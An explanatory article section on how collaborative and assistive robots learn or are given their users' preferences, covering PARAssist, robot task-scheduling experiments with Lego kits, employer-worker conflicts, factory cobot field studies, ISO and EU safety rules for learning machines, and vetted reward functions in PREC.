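*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, August 2026) describes a robot that infers which tasks a user wants help with from a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry". The robot watches which tasks the user does alone and which they hand over to it. It rates the demands of each task, such as reaching up, bending down and lifting, and learns which demands lead this user to ask for help. It then scores each action it could take by multiplying how relevant the action is to the situation by how likely the user is to want help with it. For a user who avoids bending,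 to use invented numbers, pressing the start button might score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and picking up a dropped sock 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the robot would offer to pick up the sock.

The researchers filmed three versions of a user, one who avoided reaching up, one who avoided bending down and one who avoided lifting heavy things, and ran the system ten times on each set of videos. In 29 of the 30 runs, at least one of its top two suggestions both suited the user and helped get the washing started. The preference score helped, since without it neither suggestion suited the user in seven of ten runs for reaching and six of ten for lifting. Repeated runs on the same videos show that the system is consistent, but no outside users took part, so the results don't show that it works for different people.

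PARAssist was also slow. It took about a minute on average to generate suggestions, long enough for the user to ask it to pick up a sock and then start the machine. A faster setting cut this to 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of successful runs fell to 25. The robot also has to film its user at home and keep a week's record of their activities, which some people would find too intrusive just to avoid giving full instructions. However, PARAssist only makes suggestions, so the user can reject a wrong inference by saying "no".

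### Jobs with few preferences

People have many preferences about small things in kitchens and laundry rooms. A robot can also be useful where they have few, such as when packing parts in a factory. The part and its packaging presumably determine nearly everything about how to pack it, so the robot has little to learn about the person next to it. Its success depends mostly on physical skill, which is still limited. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models can control a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips, but according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's own figures for them showed that robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

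Such clumsiness supports the view that physical skill matters more at present than a better model of the user. So do Lee and colleagues' personal-object tests, in which about half of the real arm's failures occurred even though the software had correctly identified the user's object. Workers may still care how fast a packing robot moves or which side it works from, but a factory can set these once for the whole line, and safety certification may restrict what the robot can learn afterwards.

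## Factory cobots, planned schedules and safety rules

The case for fixing a robot's objective in advance is strongest in a factory, where one good plan can work for thousands of repetitions. A factory can also show workers the robot's plan, whereas the fixed-objective robot's partner in the task-list experiment never saw its plan.

The best evidence for this approach comes from the Lego experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, in which people preferred to let a robot allocate the work.

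### A robot that hands out the work

The experiment imitated a small assembly line. Each of the 24 participants worked with a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, and with an experimenter who played a human assistant. Together they had to fetch eight kits of parts, check their contents and build them. They had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The two people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. Each job had two stations, each with room for one worker at a time.

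Any of the three could fetch a kit and either of the two people could build it, which gives six ways to staff one kit and about 1.7 million ways to staff all eight, before anyone has decided on the order. The robot used a scheduling program called Tercio, which works as follows:

1. It allocates the tasks so that the least busy member of the team has as much to do as possible.
2. It puts the tasks in order by simulating the job from start to finish. Before each commitment, it checks that the team can still meet the remaining deadlines.
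3. It moves on to the next-best allocation and does the same again. After 25 rounds, it keeps the best schedule.

The schedule set the order of the tasks but not their exact times, so people could work faster or slower than expected. Tercio made the schedule before the work began and tailored it to each participant's speed, which the researchers had measured in a training round.

Participants did the job under each of the three arrangements, in varying order:

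| Who allocated the tasks | Making the schedule | Doing the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| The person chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds the robot saved compared with a person. Faster planning matters in a workshop that has to reschedule several times a day, but much less in a factory that uses one schedule for months. The robot's schedules also shortened the work itself by about a minute, or 11%. With practice, participants improved by a similar amount, finishing their third round about a minute faster than their first, whatever the arrangement. They had no chance to practise scheduling, so they might have narrowed the gap with experience.

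Participants didn't know their times, but they noticed the difference. They were more willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks than if they shared the decision with it (p < 0.001), and more willing if they shared the decision than if they decided alone (p = 0.001). They also thought the team collaborated better, and that they and the robot understood each other better, when the robot was in charge. Gombolay and colleagues report the statistical significance of these differences but not the average ratings, so it's hard to tell how strong the preference was. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let them overrule it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

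When people allocated tasks, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. The researchers suspect the cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. If so, people's choices would be a poor guide to how they want the work divided, because a robot would mistake their optimism for a wish to do more.

A second group did the same job with a human co-leader in place of the robot. The co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio did the scheduling. Participants liked and trusted this person more than the first group had liked and trusted the robot, but who allocated the tasks made little difference to them. Only two ratings changed significantly, both about the team's performance. So people may not enjoy being scheduled for its own sake. The robot took two minutes to fetch a kit, longer than the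 average person, and couldn't build anything, so scheduling was perhaps the only thing it did well.

The participants were students and young professionals who each spent 90 minutes in a laboratory, and no robot was threatening their jobs. The robot also set the order of the tasks in all three arrangements. The results support letting a robot allocate tasks, but they can't show how people would feel about running the whole job themselves.

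### Whose wishes the schedule serves

A robot can schedule work alone and still account for its workers' wishes if it knows them. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (2017), Gombolay, Bair and colleagues tested this with the same Lego task. Before each round, 18 people told the robot whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 chose building. The robot then followed the preference, ignored it or did the opposite, and the schedules were about the same length in all three cases.

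Participants most wanted to work again with the robot that followed their preferences, and least with the one that went against them. But they also tended to rate the robot higher when it gave them more to do. The robot that went against their preferences kept participants busy for 448 seconds on average, compared with 373 for the one that followed their preferences. The human assistant built faster than most participants, so an efficient schedule usually left the fetching to the participant.

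To separate the two effects, the researchers gave another 18 people four schedules each. Each schedule contained either only the kind of task the person preferred or only the other kind, and kept them either busy or idle for much of the time. Getting preferred tasks and being busy each improved at least ten of the 21 ratings. People thought the team worked faster when they had both, although every schedule took about the same time.

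Here the robot learned the preference by asking one question, and no amount of watching would have worked better. But the answer was incomplete, because someone who says they prefer building doesn't necessarily want to stand idle until there is something to build. The designers had to discover separately that people like to be useful, and they can then make the robot assume this by default.

However, people were less aware of what the team was doing when the robot decided everything. In a third experiment, 20 people did the job under one of the three arrangements. Those with a robot-made schedule had three minutes to study it. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what everyone was doing. People made 2.1 mistakes on average if the robot had allocated all the tasks, but only 0.7 if they had chosen their own. When asked what the team had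 already done, people made 7.9 mistakes if the robot had allocated everything and 3.4 if they had done so themselves. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because people remember a plan better if they had to think about it. Gombolay and colleagues recommend leaving the main decisions to people wherever they are likely to have to step in.

### When the employer and the worker disagree

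CIRL assumes that the person and the robot share one objective. In a factory, the employer buys the robot and sets its targets, but somebody else works next to it. Both may want a good product, yet they can disagree about the pace, the breaks and who gets the interesting tasks. This conflict is mostly hidden in laboratory experiments, because students who spend an hour building Lego like to be busy, which also suits an employer. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that a tired worker near the end of a shift may want more idle time.

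Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job includes four tasks the worker likes, and that the robot can choose among three schedules:

| Schedule | Time to finish | Liked tasks the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 520 s | 1 |
| B | 540 s | 3 |
| C | 600 s | 4 |

The robot could score them with a formula such as

score = −time + λ × number of liked tasks

where λ is how many seconds of delay each liked task is worth. If λ is below 10, schedule A wins. Between 10 and 60 it is B, and above 60 it is C. By watching the worker, the robot can learn which tasks they like, but it can't learn the right value of λ. That number decides how much of the employer's time to spend on the worker's satisfaction, and the two of them have to settle it between themselves. A robot that treats the worker as its only user will lean towards C, and one that serves only the employer will lean towards A.

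The conflict also makes behaviour harder to interpret. A worker may rush to meet a quota, but a robot that assumes noisy rationality could conclude that they like working fast. If the robot then speeds up, it has aligned itself with the quota rather than with the worker's preferences. Workers may also worry that the employer will use the robot's records of their pace to raise the quota. Unlike the person in CIRL, these workers would have a reason to hide what they want. A written schedule is less flexible, but workers and their representatives can read it and object to it.

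Even a cobot that works well for the company can make a job worse. Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022), in *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, studied 115 published cases of companies that use cobots and interviewed 14 people at cobot makers and their customers. They found that cobots took over core parts of people's work without completely replacing the workers. This split the remaining work into fragments and left some workers as "robot supporters" who had lost their sense of what their job was. Adjusting the robot's speed or reach would not have prevented this, because it resulted from the decision about which tasks to automate.

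Managers usually make that decision before the robot arrives. Curzi, Callari and Lohse (2026) interviewed 26 middle managers at European manufacturers and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how managers shape the effects of collaborative systems. Much of the earlier research that Cheon and colleagues review recommends involving workers early, which lets them state their objectives while the company can still act on them.

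Conditions also vary within one organisation. Cheon and colleagues describe an earlier study of a delivery robot in two hospital units. Staff in the relaxed post-partum unit found it very helpful and came to depend on it. Staff in the medical unit, where the work was more urgent, felt that they were helping the robot. A single hospital-wide default would have suited only one unit. But the hospital could have given each unit its own settings without the robot learning anything about individual nurses.

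### How factories use cobots

Most factory cobots do much less than the robots in these experiments. *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) reports interviews with nine manufacturing experts, who described most applications as simple, with a worker pressing a button to start or stop the robot. Companies rarely moved cobots between jobs, although makers advertise this flexibility. The experts also thought that using cobots flexibly and collaboratively still required traditional robotics skills.

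*The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) describes daily work with Baxter, a two-armed cobot with a screen for a face. Sauppé and Mutlu visited three American plants that had owned a Baxter for four to eight months, and interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators. The robot cost $25,000, and its maker had designed it so that people could train it through a visual interface. At one plant it put stacks of medical cups into a bagging machine, and at another it loaded plastic tubes into a machine that filled them with silicone.

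The maintenance staff programmed the robots. Operators refilled the containers, dealt with common mistakes and reset the robots when necessary, but were not trained to program them. Early demonstrations had led the companies to expect a robot that could sense its surroundings and adapt to them. In practice it could not sense them quickly or reliably enough, so the maintenance staff rearranged everything around it until each part arrived in exactly the same place. One of them said that Baxter itself was easy to program and that the difficulty was "the precision of everything else".

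This arrangement works until the job changes. The third plant, which made office furniture, had taken its Baxter off the assembly line to train it to pack brackets into boxes. A person could have learned the job in minutes, but to teach the robot, a maintenance worker had to lay out the brackets, cardboard and box in a set pattern and then program each movement.

Breakdowns were awkward too, because operators often couldn't tell whether a nearby machine had failed, the robot had run out of material or the robot itself had a fault. The maintenance workers they called had to check one thing after another. Both groups wanted the robot to explain aloud what was wrong. Operators were busy with their own tasks and often couldn't see the robot, so they had learned to follow its work by ear. One of them knew there was a problem if it was quiet for too long. The Lego experiment's finding about awareness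 matters most during breakdowns, because a worker who has lost track of what the robot was doing will find it harder to take over.

These plants would benefit most from a robot that can find a part that has shifted by a few centimetres and report why it has stopped. Operators also suggested changes to the robot's program, the layout and their own part in the job, and one told the maintenance staff that the robot wasn't searching for parts very well. The robot's behaviour could therefore change to suit its users, but only when a colleague had time to reprogram it.

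This evidence is limited because Baxter was an early cobot, three operators are very few, and newer robots have better vision. But the general picture has been fairly stable. Seven years later, Cheon and colleagues found what they call "bounded collaboration", in which the promised collaboration only partly appears. Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*, complain that cobot researchers still overlook how companies design the work around cobots and how workers perceive it.

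### What the safety standards cover

Another reason factory cobots do so little is that every application has to be safe, whatever the robot does. The experts interviewed for *Safety First* (2021) prioritized safety when they designed and monitored cobot applications.

The main international standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as supplied, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the space around the robot. The revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. The two documents describe several ways to protect a person who shares a robot's space. The robot can stand still while the person is nearby, move only when the person guides it by hand, keep its distance, or limit the force of any contact.

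A robot that keeps its distance must always be able to stop before the person reaches it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + a margin

The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. A hypothetical robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. With a margin of 20 centimetres, it has to start braking when the person is 1.09 metres away. At half the speed, it brakes in half the time and a quarter of the distance, so this distance falls to 0.69 metres. A worker who wants the robot nearby must therefore accept a slower one.

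If the robot may touch people, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact. The limits differ by body part and are based on when contact starts to hurt. For example, a robot may press a hand against a surface with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. For a brief impact that leaves the hand free to move away, the limit is twice as high.

None of these rules concerns what the user wants. A cobot can meet every limit while it carries a mug too high, hands over the wrong part or gives one worker all the dull tasks. Following the user's wishes could also break the rules, if a user in a hurry wants the robot to move faster than the force limits allow. Cheon and colleagues contrast ISO's emphasis on speed and pressure with a definition from the US National Robotics Initiative, which describes the ideal cobot as "an adaptable partner" that copes with changes in its role,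 its teammates and their goals. A manufacturer can certify a robot as safe even if it fits no part of that description.

The standards affect adaptation indirectly, because a change to the application may require a new risk assessment. If a robot can change its own movements, the assessment has to cover every movement it might learn.

### European rules for machines that learn

European Union law covers this problem in Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the text as first published). The regulation refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that what they do can change after they leave the factory, for example through machine learning.

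The regulation allows such machines but sets conditions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops, as far as they are foreseeable at the time of sale. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase.

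The rules are stricter if the learning system performs a safety function, such as deciding whether a person is close enough that the robot must stop. An independent body, rather than the manufacturer alone, then has to assess whether the system complies. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year so that authorities can check it. This gives designers a good reason to keep learning separate from safety functions. If one system learns how high to carry a mug while a conventional one enforces the speed and force limits, the learning system performs no safety function.

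The regulation goes further than the contact limits in its section on ergonomics, which requires machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate their planned actions in a way that operators understand. Such communication would have helped the workers who had to guess why Baxter had stopped. But the regulation doesn't require a machine to find out what its operator wants, or specify whose wishes should count if the operator and the employer disagree.

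### Learning inside fixed limits

One compromise is to fix the limits and let the robot learn within them. The robot looks for the path that scores highest under its current estimate of the user's weights, among those that stay within the limits on speed, force and space. If the user wants the mug carried 5 centimetres above the table but the minimum height is 10, the robot carries it at 10. The manufacturer then has to show that everything within the limits is safe, which is easier than checking each behaviour the robot might learn.

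But the learning method must account for the limits. The hand-corrected arm raised its weight on closeness to the table by 0.2 after a push. Suppose that arm is already at its lowest permitted height and the person keeps pressing down. The planned path can't change, so the arm detects the same difference each time and adds another 0.2. After five pushes the weight has risen by 1, with no visible effect. When the arm next works at a table with a lower limit, it may drop much closer to the surface than the person wanted.

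Control engineers call a similar problem windup, and their usual remedy would work here. The robot should stop updating a weight while a limit prevents the change from taking effect. It should also tell the person that it has reached a limit. Otherwise the person can't know whether the robot isn't allowed to go lower or hasn't understood, and will keep pushing.

Fixed limits guarantee only that a robot with a mistaken objective will not injure anyone. The robot can still waste material or favour the wrong person while staying within them. Wide limits also make it hard to predict what the robot will do after a month of learning, which may matter to a company that has to guarantee the quality of its product.

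### A short list of vetted objectives

A company could restrict learning further by approving a few reward functions in advance and letting the robot choose among them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to draw up such a list, mainly for devices such as powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. In the United States, makers of medical exoskeletons have to validate the software, analyse its risks and evaluate it clinically. Doing this for every user would be impractical, while a single setting for everybody would neglect people with unusual preferences.

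Their method, called PREC, starts with many users who each label a few short recordings of the robot's movement as good or bad. It then takes three steps:

1. A neural network learns from everyone's recordings how the robot's movements change its state. It ignores the labels at this stage, so mistakes in them can't affect it.
2. The program divides the users into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward function. It assigns every user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, retrains each function on the labels of its members and repeats this several times.
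3. It trains one way of moving for each group.

In an invented example of how the program assigns users, one reward function gives each of a person's ten labels a probability of 80%, and another gives each of them 60%. Together, the ten labels are (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18, times as likely under the first function, so the program assigns the person to that function's group.

A small group's reward function could fit the quirks of just two or three people. To prevent this, labels from users outside the group also count, at 5% of the weight of members' labels. With 30 users in five equal groups, the 24 outsiders together count for slightly more than one additional member.

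Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, who differed in how much they cared about posture, steady speed, energy use and similar factors. Each user labelled 50 or 100 recordings. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users better than one shared reward function did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. It also beat methods that tailored the reward to each individual. A set of 50 or 100 labels gives little information about one person, and pooling labels from similar people reduces the errors. These advantages largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

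This helps much as a good prior did in the search missions, except that the robot can choose among several averages. It should work best where people fall into a few types, as Nikolaidis and colleagues found in their assembly studies. Cautious soldiers and bold ones could each get a suitable adviser, and the army would have to approve only two advisers.

The evidence is still thin, because no real people or physical robots took part and none of the reward functions went through an approval process. A short list also serves some users badly. On the four-legged robot, the average satisfaction score was 0.47 out of 1, but it was 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. Someone whose wishes match none of the groups gets the option for the nearest group, and more labels from that person won't add a new option to the list.

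The company decides how many groups to use, and can use fewer where regulators are strict. In a factory, the employer would again decide which preferences are available. It could, for example, let workers choose between a fast setting and a very fast one but not offer a slow one.

Workers could also pick from an approved list themselves, so the robot would have nothing to infer. But they would need to know what each option means. PREC's groups come out of the data without names, so somebody would first have to watch the robot work under each reward function and describe the differences in words.
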